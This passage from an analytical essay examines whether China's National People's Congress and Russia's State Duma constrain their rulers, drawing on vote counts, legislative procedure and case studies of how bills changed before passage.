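The delegates got one line added to the resolution, promising more research into the problems already identified. The government then started work with what Shi and Ji call unprecedented speed, and the Congress of 1993 did not discuss the dam. The cost estimate, excluding interest and inflation, rose from 57 billion yuan in 1992 to 75.1 billion by May 1993. The editors of Shi and Ji's account suspect that officials withheld the realistic figure until after the vote. If so, the need for approval led officials to understate the cost to the delegates rather than change the dam.

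An earlier petition by delegates may have helped to prolong a delay to the project, but it did not cause the delay. In January 1989, Vice-Premier Yao Yilin told a closed meeting that the project could not start within five years. In March, 272 delegates petitioned to postpone it until the next century, and on April 3 Yao repeated his statement to reporters. The project was revived within three years.

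Supporters of the dam cared about the margin. In the six months before the vote, they spent several hundred thousand yuan on tours of the site for about 3,500 people, including members of the Congress. One delegate, Zhou Lang, wondered why the Congress had to vote on this project when it had never examined the Daya Bay nuclear power station. Some of his colleagues suspected that the people in charge wanted to share the blame. Approval by 3,000 delegates helps do that, especially if few of them object.

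### Did the courts respond?

Leaders noticed the bad votes, but the votes don't seem to have pushed the courts into changes that satisfied the delegates. After the March 2001 session, Premier Zhu Rongji admitted that the results were "quite serious", according to The Irish Times' *Chinese parliament sends signal to party*. Approval should have recovered if the courts had made such changes, but from 2006 to 2013 it moved between 75 and 83 percent with no upward trend.

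The officials who gave the reports did not visibly suffer either. Wang Shengjun, president of the Supreme People's Court from 2008 to 2013, presented its two worst-received reports of the Hu years. He served his full term and then became a vice-chairman of the Standing Committee, with 98 percent of delegates supporting him. Cao Jianming, the chief prosecutor, got 77 percent for his report in 2009, kept his job for another nine years and then became a vice-chairman too.

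Caixin's *Legislators’ Disapproval of Supreme Court Work Report Grows Slightly* (2019) links the court's better vote results after 2013 to Xi's anti-corruption campaign and notes that the court had begun trying to correct wrongful convictions. An (2015), in the state-run China Daily, took the fall in votes against the court's report, from 378 in 2014 to 213 in 2015, as recognition of legal reform. If so, delegates were responding to the courts. It is much harder to show that the courts responded to delegates, since Xi had his own reasons to attack corruption and bring courts into line.

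A vote count also gives officials little guidance on what to fix. Caixin's *High Work Report Approval Rating Should Not Derail Push for Judicial Reform* (2017) reports that the Congress gave no details of why delegates had voted no that year. A judge who wanted to win them over would have had to guess. In the same article, Zhang Jianwei, a law professor, warned the judicial authorities not to let the high approval rate distract them from the system's underlying problems.

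The preparations for each session are better evidence of a response. *The Case of Dwindling NPC Delegate Bills* (Changhao Wei, 2025) cites Standing Committee work plans that show the committee arranging since 2020 for the courts, prosecutors and government to brief delegates beforehand, including on how they have acted on delegates' proposals. This gives the courts some reason to act, so that they have something to report. At most, it constrains institutions beneath the leadership. The leadership can use that constraint as it likes, and the 605 votes against a court gave Xi information about that court.

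### Why the dissent faded

Wei thinks dissent declined partly because the party now selects delegates more for loyalty. Delegates change only every five years, so if this is right, the vote counts should show approval jumping when a new Congress first meets and staying fairly level in between. New delegates took their seats in 2013 and 2018.

| Approval rate | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
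|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court report | 75% | 84% | 91% | 91% | 92% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| Budget | 78% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 98% |

The largest rise in the court's approval vote, from 75 percent in 2013 to 91 percent two years later, came from almost the same delegates. The Diplomat notes that since 2012 election documents have expressly told provinces to choose delegates who support the party's leadership, but the first Congress to meet after that instruction gave the court one of its worst results.

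Selection is a better explanation for the 2018 votes. Roughly three quarters of the delegates that year had never served before, according to NPC Observer's *(Still) Mostly Han Men* (2023), and votes against the budget fell from 208 to 87. But approval of the budget had already risen by four points the year before, and approval of the court fell back in 2019. So selection may well explain part of the later decline in dissent, and hardly any of the court's recovery between 2013 and 2015.

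Fear of exposure is the obvious alternative explanation. The manufacturer of the voting machines says they never record who cast a vote, but The China Project reports several reasons to doubt that delegates believe this. Delegates complain that their neighbours can see which button they press. Jiang Ping, a prominent legal scholar, said in 2010 that an insider had told him the machines could identify voters on request. Leaders supposedly once confronted a delegate, Liao Hui, after discovering that he had opposed every item of the session.

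These stories show that delegates had reason to worry, but they mostly concern the Hu years, when hundreds of delegates voted no anyway. In the 2013 paper ballot for vice-president, only dissenters had to mark the paper, yet 80 delegates voted against the nominee, Li Yuanchao. One delegate voted against the nominee in 2018 and none did in 2023, probably with the same design of ballot. If fear explains the change, delegates must have come to expect worse consequences, since they had risked being seen all along.

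A general fear of voting no does not explain the table very well either. Between 2014 and 2016, support for the court rose by seven points while support for the budget did not change, and in 2016, 299 delegates still voted against the budget. Delegates who dared to oppose the finance ministry could presumably have opposed the court. This suggests some of them had changed their minds about the courts, or at least thought they should not seem to criticize a campaign so closely associated with Xi.

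The same was true in 2026, when only three delegates failed to support the government report. At least 41 of the 44 who voted against the court must therefore have voted for the government report. They may have thought that the government was doing a better job, or that opposing a court was safer than opposing the premier.

Better-prepared proposals could also have raised approval, especially if abstentions often come from people who feel uninformed, as they did in the vote on the dam. But the briefings Wei describes began in 2020, when most of the rise was over. For laws, most of the preparation happens in the Standing Committee, which often revises bills before the full congress sees them. This may have helped reduce dissent on legislation, which had reached 131 votes against and 83 abstentions on the Charity Law in 2016. Revising bills does not explain why approval of reports on the past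 year's work also rose.

Real agreement is the hardest explanation to test. All six reports gained support in 2014, when new leaders presented most of them. New leaders don't explain the rise by themselves, because the court also got a new president in 2008 and its approval fell the next year. The bigger change was the anti-corruption campaign. Delegates who hated corruption would have voted yes because they supported the campaign, and those with something to hide would have voted yes to avoid attention. The China Project concludes that genuine support and greater control probably both played a part, which seems right, but the vote counts don't show how much each contributed. Finding out would take evidence from outside the hall, such as what delegates tell people they trust.

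### The 2025 law on delegates

In March 2025 the Congress voted 2,881 to 3, with no abstentions, to amend the law that governs its own members (NPC Observer, 2025). The amendments mostly wrote existing practice into law, and they came too late to explain the decline in dissent.

The law now requires delegates to uphold the party's leadership. The bodies that supervise them must keep records of their performance and publish some of the contents, and the law sets out how ineffective delegates may be forced to resign. According to The Diplomat, the records seem to be meant mainly to help officials decide whom to nominate again. Local rules list what a file may contain, such as attendance, proposals, training and contact with constituents. The lists don't include how a delegate voted, but a delegate who wants another term still has little reason to risk a dissenting vote that someone might record.

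The amendments also require courts, ministries and other state bodies to stay in close contact with delegates and invite them to take part in relevant work, and they give priority to some proposals from delegates. Together, the changes favour delegates who bring useful complaints about schools or hospitals and cause no political trouble. Delegates' bills also go through more screening. Delegates submitted 269 bills in 2025, the third year in a row below 300, and Changhao Wei infers that officials now filter out some that are politically unsuitable or don't fit an agency's priorities.

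### Two defeats

The full congress has never rejected anything, but its Standing Committee and other congresses occasionally have. On February 14, 2001, the city congress of Shenyang voted down the annual report of the city's intermediate court. CCTV's *China's NPC tightening supervisory powers* describes this as the first time a people's congress had rejected a court's report.

The city was in the middle of a large corruption scandal at the time. That August, China Daily (2001) reported that two deputy court presidents in Shenyang had just lost their posts for taking bribes, and that the scandal also involved the deputy head of the intermediate court. The investigation could have led to these dismissals without the congress. The delegates may also have dared to vote no because the court was already in trouble. In either case, the vote went against a local court, and a national leadership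 that wanted to be seen fighting corruption had no obvious reason to object.

The Standing Committee's defeat of a highway bill in April 1999 was more awkward, because Premier Zhu had backed it. He wanted to replace the hundreds of tolls that local officials charged on roads with a fuel tax. The vote was 77 to 6 in favour, with 42 abstentions, but the bill failed because it needed 78 votes, a majority of all 154 members. One more vote in favour from the 29 members who did not vote would have passed it. This looks like the kind of defeat that Saiegh's argument predicts, in which the government misjudged its support, in this case only slightly.

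According to South China Morning Post's *Snub for Zhu as fuel tax proposal rejected*, some members feared that the tax would burden farmers, and those who spoke for local interests called the bill a retreat to central planning. Tolls were an important source of income for local governments.

The Standing Committee passed the amendments that October. South China Morning Post's *NPC drives through controversial highway tax amendments* reports that the finance minister told members the government planned to compensate farmers according to the size of their plots. This directly answered the farmers' objection, so it is a fair guess that the defeat led to the concession, although the ministry may already have been planning something similar in April. If so, the Standing Committee delayed one of the country's top leaders by six months and forced a concession, which is more than any vote in the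 full congress is known to have done.

Farmers then waited years to learn whether the promise would be kept, because the government had still not imposed the fuel tax in November 2008. It no longer needed the Standing Committee's approval. A tax official pointed out in China Daily's *Fuel tax 'needs no further legislative approval'* (2008) that the 1999 law had already let the government introduce the tax whenever it thought the time was right.

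## How Chinese bills change before the vote

The Standing Committee has voted down only one bill, the highway bill of 1999, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs*. Nearly all other bills eventually pass, but some take many years and others change greatly after they are submitted. If the Chinese legislature constrains anyone, most of the evidence should be in what happens before the vote.

### From ministry to vote

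A law usually begins as an entry in a five-year legislative plan. The Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional staff of more than 200, collects proposals from ministries, provinces, party bodies, scholars and others, and ranks them by urgency and readiness. Party leaders must approve the plan before the legislature adopts it.

A government bill then goes through the executive phase, which begins when one ministry writes a draft and negotiates over it with the other ministries and agencies that have a stake in the subject. After several rounds of revision, the Ministry of Justice reviews the draft, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves it. The State Council sometimes also publishes the draft for comment. If the bill concerns political institutions or an important part of the economy, party leaders may also have to approve it before it goes to the legislature.

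Some bills come from the legislature's own bodies rather than from ministries. *Activating the National People's Congress* (Chen and Stepan 2017) puts these bodies' share of proposals at 26 percent for 2008 to 2013 and 42 percent for the following three years.

China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026) describes the normal procedure, in which the Standing Committee gives a bill three readings, each at a separate session, before voting. At the first reading, someone from the body that drafted the bill explains it and the members discuss it in small groups. The legislature then publishes the draft for comment, and its staff prepare a new version for the next session. The 51 bills that went through three readings between 2018 and 2023 took about ten months on average, by NPC Observer's count. The longest wait tends to come after the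 first reading, because under internal rules the major issues should generally be settled before the second. An undisputed bill can pass after two readings or even one.

Members of the Standing Committee cannot put an amendment to a vote themselves. They give their opinions in small groups, and the staff of the Legislative Affairs Commission write them down. *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (Fan, Wei and Hu, 2018) describes how the staff combine these opinions with those of ministries, provinces, experts and the public, then send recommended changes to the Constitution and Law Committee, the only body that can submit a revised bill. This committee has 19 members, only about eleven of them full-time, and no staff of its own, so it relies heavily on the commission. It sees only summaries of the public comments. Some Chinese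 scholars think the commission uses this position to filter out views that the legislature's leaders dislike. People who lost an argument at an earlier stage also lobby the commission to reopen the question.

Party leaders are involved at this stage too. They expect the Standing Committee to ask for their instructions on major issues, and *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC* (Wei, 2022) lists the party's Politburo Standing Committee and two party commissions among the bodies that review drafts directly. The party was less strict in 1979, when it let the commission's newly created predecessor draft laws without asking for instructions, and that body produced seven bills in three months. Today, by the time members vote on an important law, party leaders may have approved the plan that listed it, the bill that entered the legislature and the answers to its most disputed questions. If the law differs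 from the bill, the leaders most likely wanted the change or did not mind it. The Economist wrote in 2012 that the Standing Committee often pushed back against party leaders by insisting on substantial revisions, but NPC Observer doubts that this is still true under Xi.

Some important laws go on to the full congress in March for a final reading. Most changes there refine the wording, but in 2017 the delegates' discussions changed the substance of a law. The draft civil law made rescuers liable if, through gross negligence, they caused undue major harm to the person they were helping. A week into the session, a new draft required the injured person to prove this. Three days later, the final version removed the rescuer's liability.

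### Delay

China's legislature almost never rejects a bill, but it passes many laws late. Truex found in *Authoritarian Gridlock?* that 48 percent of laws did not pass within the period specified in the legislative plans, and that about 12 percent took more than ten years. Some of this delay may reflect optimistic planning. NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020) explains that the plans divide projects into categories, and that only those most ready are supposed to pass within the five-year term. Others are listed because they need more work.

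Truex argues that laws pass when the ruling coalition is not divided over them, or when sudden public attention makes the problem urgent. The Foreign Investment Law roughly fits this explanation, although the urgency came from abroad. A 2015 draft stalled, probably because central and local agencies were competing over it, and a new version passed in 2019 as the trade war with the United States escalated.

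A delay is evidence of constraint only if somebody wanted the law sooner and had to wait for others to agree, and it matters who had to wait. The legislature was the one held back on the Oversight Law, which sets out how people's congresses supervise the government and the courts. The law passed in 2006, fifteen years after drafting began. NPC Observer's *October 2024* (2024) attributes much of the delay to two disputed powers. One would have let congresses intervene in how courts and prosecutors handled individual cases. The Standing Committee initially supported this, but the courts and prosecutors fought it and won. The other would have let congresses review individual officials' performance, and the legislature's own leaders dropped it because it might have disrupted the party's control over appointments.

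The Property Law is a better example of leaders having to wait. The legislature's leaders planned to pass it in 2006 and published a draft online in July 2005. The next month Gong Xiantian, a law professor at Peking University, posted an open letter arguing that the bill violated the constitution by protecting private property equally with public property, and that it would encourage people to privatize state assets illegally. The debate that followed surprised the leaders. They held more readings, bringing the total to eight, and passed the law in March 2007. Gong and his supporters do not seem to have got what they wanted, since Wu Bangguo, the Standing Committee's chairman, defended equal protection to the end and the law kept it. They did delay a law that Wu was keen to finish. But they were members of the public making an ideological argument that party leaders found hard to ignore,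 and it is not clear how much the legislature's power to reject the bill contributed to the delay.

The number of readings is not a good measure of progress either. The legislature's leaders may end work on a bill that has sat untouched for two years. Caixin's *Legal Deadline Threatens Passage of Securities Law* (2019) reports that the Standing Committee gave a revision of the Securities Law its second reading in April 2017, exactly two years after the first, to stop it from lapsing, although there were still significant disagreements about the draft.

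### How much the text changes

Two research projects have compared bills with the laws they became. Jiang (2024) measured how much of the original text survived in 167 bills that passed between 2008 and 2022. The amount of change was moderately high and varied a lot between bills. Jiang left out another 200 bills that the legislature handled in packages. Most of those made minor revisions to existing laws and changed very little before passage, so including them would lower the average.

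Yang, Yu and Liu compared 133 bills from 2008 to 2023 with the final laws using edit distance, which is roughly the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They also conclude that the legislature actively shapes laws, but they disagree with Jiang about why some bills change more than others.

Yang and colleagues found that public concern significantly increases how much bills change, while Jiang found no confirmation that public opinion matters. The two samples cover nearly the same years, so the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers measured public opinion and which bills they included. Public concern also tends to attract the attention of party leaders, which Yang and colleagues found increases change too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

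The history of public comment suggests that both results could be partly right. The legislature first asked for comments on a bill in 1988, by printing it in newspapers, and published only 13 drafts in the next twenty years. In 2008 its leaders decided to publish the first draft of nearly every bill, and in 2013 they extended this to later drafts. It has published almost 350 drafts since 2008. Most attract little notice, but a few cause an uproar. In 2023 a bill on minor offences would have punished clothing or speech that was "detrimental to the spirit of the Chinese people". The public sent in almost 126,000 comments, and the phrase disappeared from later drafts. The backlash very likely contributed to that change. But if only a few bills in a hundred change in this way, a statistical study might well find no general effect.

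People also miss things before a bill passes. The same bill became law in June 2025 after a long process, but an obscure clause caused an outcry just over a month before the law was to take effect. The clause required officials to seal the records of people who had committed these offences (Wei 2025, *Year in Review*).

The disagreement about bureaucratic division is harder to resolve. Jiang found that bills change more when more ministries and provinces take part in the legislative phase. Yang and colleagues found that fragmentation of the bureaucracy reduces change. Participation and fragmentation are different quantities, so both findings could be true. Ten ministries will ask for more amendments than two, but if several of them share authority over the same subject, they may be unable to agree on new wording, and the vague draft stays as it is. Yang and colleagues describe something like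 this in their case study of the Food Safety Law, where competition between agencies produced an ambiguous draft and public concern later weakened the agencies' control over it. The causation in Jiang's result could also run partly the other way, because a ministry that hears that a bill is being rewritten has a good reason to get involved.

Both studies share a weakness, which is that the amount of text changed in a bill doesn't show how much the policy changed. Removing the rescuers' liability in 2017 took only a few words but changed who would pay for an injury. In 2020 the drafters of the Civil Code expanded a ban on sexual harassment by "speech or conduct" to name text and images as well, which added words but probably changed the policy much less.

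Neither study gives much reason to think that the legislature constrains party leaders. If bills change more when party leaders pay attention to them, the leaders are probably using the legislative phase to get what they want from ministries. Jiang reads the 2024 results as support for power-sharing theory, arguing that the legislature helps the regime manage relations within the elite. This is a weaker kind of power-sharing than Boix and Svolik had in mind, because giving provinces and ministries a say in the wording of a food safety law does not help a leader's allies catch him breaking his promises to them.

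### Reversions

Comparing a bill with the final law misses whatever happened before the bill reached the legislature. Jiang (2026) partly addressed this by adding an earlier version. For some government bills, the public can read the draft the State Council released, the draft the legislature released after the first reading, and the final law. Jiang matched the three texts article by article and looked for reversions, meaning changes made in the executive phase and undone in the legislative phase.

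Suppose the State Council's draft of a safety law covers all factories. After the comment period, the State Council exempts small factories and sends the bill to the legislature. The final law covers all factories again. Someone who compared only the earliest draft with the law would not see that the owners of small factories had won an exemption and then lost it.

Jiang found 158 reversions in 45 bills that passed between 2008 and 2023, with at least one in 40 of them. Reversions were most common in bills on health, safety and the environment, and usually concerned whom the law covered, which agency would enforce it, or what the penalties were. Tax bills had few or none, perhaps because the State Council settles tax disputes before a bill leaves the Council.

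This is some of the best evidence that the Chinese legislature does more than tidy up the drafting. The law differed from what the State Council had approved. Claims of hidden influence usually lack this kind of written record of what the proposer had settled on before it met resistance.

One cannot tell from the texts who was responsible. Jiang thinks the people behind reversions had lost out in the executive phase. In this account, some did not know about a change until the legislature published the bill. Others knew and were too weak to stop it, but found allies among legislators, experts and the public once the argument was in the open. Noble has a similar theory about disputes inside the Russian executive. The State Council may also have changed its mind about some of these points, since its departments take part in the legislature's discussions. To know how often the State Council gets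 its way, one would need the number of changes that survived as well as the 158 reversions.

The way the sample was selected is a bigger problem. The legislature passed 92 bills of this kind in the period and published its own draft for 81. The State Council had published an earlier draft for only 45, and it chose which drafts to publish. The bills in the sample were less likely than the rest to concern foreign affairs or security, to have both a government sponsor and an outside one, to be a low priority, or to date from 2008 to 2013. Jiang warns against generalizing to bills of those types.

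The missing security bills matter most, because party leaders presumably have firm views on security and ministries have less room to reopen a decision. So 40 out of 45 is probably too high for Chinese legislation as a whole. Publication may also cause some of the reversions. A ministry that can point to the State Council's earlier text can more easily argue for restoring it, and the same ministry might have given up if the State Council had kept its draft secret.

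### Who won and who lost

The Anti-Monopoly Law of 2007 shows how a ministry that loses in the cabinet can still get its way in the legislature. China needed a competition law after it joined the World Trade Organization. The Ministry of Commerce wrote a draft in 2004 that applied to every industry and put enforcement under one authority. Agencies that regulated particular industries did not want a competition authority intervening in them, and large state-owned companies did not want to be subject to one. They lobbied the leaders of the State Council, who agreed in 2006 to exempt the regulated industries.

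The Ministry of Commerce and the competition lawyers who had helped with the draft could not stop this. Once the bill was in the legislature, they tried again, working with members of the Standing Committee, academics and the press. The legislature removed the exemption, a defeat for the industry regulators and state companies.

The leaders of the State Council had approved the exemption, so formally they lost too. That makes the case slightly stronger evidence of constraint than one ministry beating another. But they had granted the exemption under pressure from the regulators and companies, and may not have cared much whether it survived. The case would show a constraint on the top leadership if the premier or the party leaders had tried to keep the exemption and failed, but nothing in the known history of the law suggests that this happened.

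In the other well-known case, the 2014 revision of the Environmental Protection Law, the weak draft came from the legislature itself. Public anger about pollution had put the revision on the agenda in 2011. The Ministry of Environmental Protection proposed strict rules, but the legislature's environment committee largely ignored them and produced a mild bill. The bill suited local governments and the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful planning agency. Industrial companies and business associations had sided with the commission.

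The ministry did not see how much the committee had weakened its proposals until the legislature published the bill. The ministry then published a detailed criticism, which Chinese ministries rarely do. Chen and Stepan add that many law professors made similar complaints in an open letter to Wu Bangguo. The legislature's Law Committee eventually sided with them, and the law that passed in 2014 had tougher penalties and closer supervision of polluters.

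The environment ministry, its experts and its allies among environmental groups beat the planning agency, industry and local governments. A committee of the legislature also had to back down. The ministry's side won because the draft was published and they had a second chance to argue their case. There is little sign that anyone feared the Standing Committee would vote no. The top leadership probably lost nothing. Chen and Stepan argue that party leaders encourage the legislature to act as a counterweight to ministries in areas such as pollution, where inaction could lead to protests.

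They contrast this with the law on foreign non-governmental organizations, which implemented one of Xi's national security initiatives. The Ministry of Public Security led the drafting and was to take over supervision of these groups from the Ministry of Civil Affairs. Many local governments objected because they feared the groups would leave and take their money with them. The ambassadors of Canada, the European Union, Germany, Japan and the United States sent letters of concern. The Standing Committee passed the law anyway in April 2016, with strict rules on reporting and supervision.

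According to NPC Observer, however, the final law was much milder than earlier drafts, probably because of heated arguments behind the scenes. Both accounts may be right if the critics won on details but lost on the main point. Party leaders more clearly wanted something specific from this law than from the others discussed here. The softening would amount to a constraint on them if they had wanted the harsher provisions, but the security ministry may have wanted those more than Xi did.

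### The retirement age

China's retirement ages had been 60 for men, 55 for women in office jobs and 50 for women in manual jobs since the 1950s. People were living far longer, and an official projection in 2019 showed the main pension fund running out of money by 2035. The party put a higher retirement age on its agenda in 2013. But state media polls repeatedly showed overwhelming opposition, and the government produced no concrete plan for more than a decade.

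The Standing Committee then approved a higher retirement age very quickly. The agenda for its next session, announced in late August 2024, did not mention retirement (Wei 2024, *August 2024*). When the session opened on September 10, the committee announced that it was considering a plan, and it approved the plan on September 13. Over fifteen years, the retirement age will rise to 63 for men and to 58 or 55 for women. Workers will also have to pay into the system for at least 20 years instead of 15 to receive a pension.

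*Delaying Retirement via Procedural Shortcut* explains how this was possible. The Standing Committee can pass a "decision" that has the force of law after a single reading and without public comment. It normally uses such decisions for short measures on narrow or urgent matters. The retirement decision's main text had only five articles, but it also approved a long set of detailed rules in the State Council's name. The official report on members' comments covered only the main text, so members probably had little chance to change the detailed rules. The essay argues that the shortcut was also legally doubtful, because a 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law seems to require the full procedure for decisions of this kind.

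The government had a fairly obvious motive for not inviting public comment on the retirement age. Two rounds of labour legislation, in 2007 and 2012, had together drawn almost 750,000 comments. A comment period this time would have invited at least as much anger and might have delayed the plan by months or years. People complained online anyway, and censors removed most of what they wrote. The state news agency's announcement on Weibo, a social media site, drew more than 5,200 replies. Four days later, about two dozen were still visible, none of them critical.

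Public opinion did constrain the leadership here. It delayed a policy that the party had repeatedly promised, and it may have softened the final plan, which phases in slowly and lets people retire up to three years early if they have contributed for long enough. But for most of the delay, the legislature had no bill to object to. The leaders were worried about the public, as they would have been without a legislature.

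The shortcut suggests that the normal procedure has some force, since the government would have had less reason to avoid public comment if it had no effect. But party leaders could bypass the procedure on an issue they considered urgent, which a ministry seeking an ordinary law usually cannot do. Public comment and repeated readings therefore bind the ministries much more than the leadership. In 2025, the legislature also skipped the second comment period on the Private Economy Promotion Law, which was meant to reassure private businesses, so the government does not use shortcuts only for unpopular measures.

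### Shelved bills

The Standing Committee can stop working on a bill instead of voting it down. NPC Observer counts four bills that the committee rejected this way up to 2017, and the committee has shelved at least three more since.

Chen and Stepan go further and write that the Standing Committee has "frequently vetoed" government bills since 2015. Their main example is a State Council package of changes to 26 laws, on subjects from business registration to prices. Members complained that the package was hasty and broke the rule that a single bill may amend several laws only if the changes concern the same issue. Chen and Stepan say the Standing Committee voted against it. This is hard to reconcile with NPC Observer's finding that only the highway bill has ever failed a vote, so "veto" is probably too strong for most of these episodes. The objection also concerned how the State Council had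 packaged its proposals, so the government could meet it by submitting them separately.

Another bill failed after public criticism. It would have moved four types of lawsuits against the government from intermediate courts to lower ones, according to Caixin's *Anticipating a Renewed Push for Citizens Suing Officials* (2023). Critics said this could make it harder for citizens to sue. The Standing Committee first considered the bill in December 2022, and its leaders ended the review in August 2023, as Caixin reported in *China's Top Legislature Axes Controversial Draft Amendment Over Litigation Against Government* (2023). They did not wait for the two-year limit, which suggests that someone wanted the bill dropped. The critics may have persuaded the committee's leaders, but the public record does not show whether party leaders had an opinion.

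In June 2024 the legislature shelved two more bills, this time for a known reason. One, from the Supreme People's Court, covered the enforcement of civil judgments and assumed that this would remain the courts' job. Others wanted to consider moving enforcement to a separate body, a question that party reform plans had left open. The NPC Constitution and Law Committee's *关于终止审议《中华人民共和国民事强制执行法（草案）》的报告* (2024), its report on ending the review, says that the party's central leadership had to decide this before any law settled it. Wei gives the same explanation for the failure of the other bill, which would have authorized trials of new rules for rural housing land.

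The process constrained the Supreme People's Court, which had waited two years and got nothing. But the legislature was waiting to be told what the leadership wanted, not resisting it. Wei expects that bills on both subjects may come back once the legislature knows.

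## Russia's State Duma under Putin

In December 2008, when Vladimir Putin was prime minister, his government introduced a treason bill drafted by the Federal Security Service (FSB), successor to the KGB. The State Duma, the 450-seat lower house of parliament, first voted on it almost four years later, on 21 September 2012, and approved it by 449 to 0. Under the bill, prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a suspect's activities were "hostile". It also widened the definition of treason from harming Russia's "external security" to harming its security in general, which one lawyer with experience of such cases said could mean almost anything.

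Deputies approve a bill's general idea at first reading, settle amendments at second and confirm the final text at third. In October 2012 the treason bill passed its second reading without discussion, with 85 percent of deputies in favour, and its third reading three minutes later, with 83 percent. Putin, by then president again, signed it in November.

Those last two months look like pure rubber-stamping, unlike the four years before them. Noble found that the president's staff, not deputies, had held the bill up. In January 2009 the staff of Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, stopped it because they thought its wording could be interpreted too broadly. It moved again once Putin had replaced him.

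The text changed by 37 percent, which does not fit a pure rubber stamp either. The amendments made the bill harsher, for example by adding an aggravating circumstance for taking state secrets abroad. This does not fit co-optation theory, which would explain the changes as concessions to the bill's opponents, mainly human rights activists, who wanted a milder law. One of the sponsors was a former FSB officer, so the FSB may have been updating its own bill after the long wait, though Noble admits the evidence is limited.

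Whether anyone constrained the ruler depends on who ruled Russia in 2009. If Medvedev did, his staff were restraining a security agency under him. If Putin still did, Medvedev's staff held up a bill from the ruler's own government for years. Some analysts suspected that the two men staged their disagreements to make the regime look pluralistic. Noble thinks this suspicion can be taken too far, since they differed publicly on other bills too. In any case, Medvedev's power to stop the bill did not come from the deputies, since he could also have refused to sign it.

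### Why ministries argue in the Duma

Noble's general argument starts with the ministries, which write bills in their own fields and tend to write what suits them. Other agencies are supposed to catch this in the executive phase, when each must sign off on the draft. Andrei Belousov, then an adviser to Putin, said that getting these sign-offs sometimes takes a year.

Ministries therefore look for ways to avoid seeking other agencies' consent. A deputy's proposals do not need it, so a ministry can hand its bill or amendment to a friendly deputy. It can also submit a bill without the contentious parts and add them just before the second reading, when opponents have little time to react. In 2015 the communications ministry planned to use deputies to amend the government's bill on the postal service, because the government was divided over whether to privatize the post office.

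The agencies that lost or were left out can use the same stage to find out what a bill contains and try to change it, so even fully obedient deputies have to wait until the executive's members agree. Noble (2020), in *Authoritarian Amendments*, argues that this chance to review and amend bills helps a divided executive manage mistrust among its members, who cannot fully monitor one another or be sure that a deal made in cabinet will last.

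In 2012, for example, the finance ministry wanted a bill to limit how much oil revenue the government could spend when prices were high. The limit depended on an average of past oil prices, and after ministries argued about how many years to include, Putin announced a compromise. At the cabinet meeting on 28 June, Medvedev, by then prime minister, said the matter had been discussed with the president and hardly needed more debate.

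Belousov, then the economy minister, asked for a small technical change to adjust the average for inflation. The finance minister said this would make a significant difference. Two deputy prime ministers sided with Belousov. Medvedev sent the bill to the Duma anyway and left the question open.

The argument continued in the Duma for months, and deputies twice put off work on amendments, apparently because the ministries still disagreed. Belousov's ministry also wanted a reserve fund to count as full at 5 percent of national output instead of 7, so that further oil money would go to a fund that could partly pay for infrastructure. Deputies submitted this amendment on the ministry's behalf. At the last moment Putin took the finance ministry's side, and the deputies of United Russia, the ruling party, quickly changed their minds.

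The two ministries constrained each other during those months, but nobody constrained Putin, who ended the dispute over the threshold when he chose to. The deputies' power to vote no mattered very little, but the legislative phase gave the economy ministry time and another chance to amend the text, much as it did for the agencies behind the Chinese reversions.

Many changes involve no conflict, because the government often introduces bills before it has finished working on them. Noble examined 264 bills that the government introduced between July 2014 and July 2015, and about 13 percent came with a formal note that they needed further development. The government's website also listed 72 sets of its own amendments to bills before the Duma between 2013 and 2015, including 40 to bills it had introduced itself. Both counts are incomplete, since ministries also make changes informally and through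 deputies.

### Why government bills failed

The Duma of the 1990s sometimes defeated the government. In September 1997, for instance, only 32 percent of deputies voted for a bill on helping citizens who were drunk. The shares of presidential and government bills that became law then rose steeply, and at almost the same rate, as United Russia came to dominate the chamber.

Noble traced all 39 executive bills that failed between 2008 and 2013 and found one clear defeat for the government. Deputies rejected its bill on the time allowed for examining trademark applications in favour of an identical one that some of them had submitted earlier, so the government still got the law it wanted.

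Bills failed most often because they had become unnecessary. One such bill would have kept the tax on extracting tin ore in the Far East at zero for five years. It passed its first reading with 400 votes, and almost a year later a committee recommended rejecting it. By then deputies had copied its wording into another finance ministry bill, which had become law.

The Duma's most impressive-looking defeat of a bill came in November 2013, when deputies rejected a plan for a state agency to invest Russia's oil funds, worth about $146 billion. Putin had effectively withdrawn his support for the plan in June. The budget committee's chairman called the rejection a sign of the Duma's maturity, and several Duma committees had criticized the bill. But the economy ministry and the central bank had also opposed the agency, and one journalist attributed the fierceness of the deputies' criticism to the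 president's staff. The deputies' objections may have helped to persuade Putin, but there is no sign that they forced him to drop the plan.

The only presidential bill to fail in this period was Medvedev's reform of Duma elections. Putin introduced a different reform after returning to the presidency, and Medvedev's bill was withdrawn ten days later.

### How much the bills changed

Noble also compared the first and final texts of 1,150 executive bills that became law between 2003 and 2013. He left out budgets, treaties and a few bills with unusable texts.

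His more detailed measure compares how often each word appears in the bill and in the law. It equals the number of words added or the number removed, whichever is larger, so a replaced word counts once. If amendments remove 30 words and add 50, that counts as 30 replacements and 20 additions, or 50 changed words. The measure ignores word order, so moving a paragraph doesn't count as a change. The 37 percent for the treason bill comes from this method.

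To track amendments over time, Noble measured how much each bill's length changed. Almost nine in ten bills got longer. The average change rose from around 30 percent in 2003 to around 85 percent in 2013, while the Duma was becoming more obedient. If amendments came mainly from independent deputies, amendments should have become rarer.

The average is somewhat misleading because a few bills grew enormously. A bill on fees for registering aircraft entered the Duma with just over 200 words and left with almost 10,000, after amendments added articles on tax, customs and the central bank. The typical bill changed much less, and the median rose only from about 14 percent at the start of the period to about 21 percent at the end. More text also does not have to mean more constraint. The aircraft bill's new articles may have been useful to several agencies without taking anything away from the agency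 that wrote the bill.

To find out what predicted the changes, Noble compared 313 bills from 2003 to 2007 with 837 from 2008 to 2013, when Russia was more firmly authoritarian. He measured debate on each bill by the length of the web page with the bill's Duma floor transcripts. The percentages below show how much more a bill's text changed when a given predictor was one standard deviation higher.

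| Predictor | 2003–2007 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Days from introduction to publication as a law | 19% more change | 44% more change |
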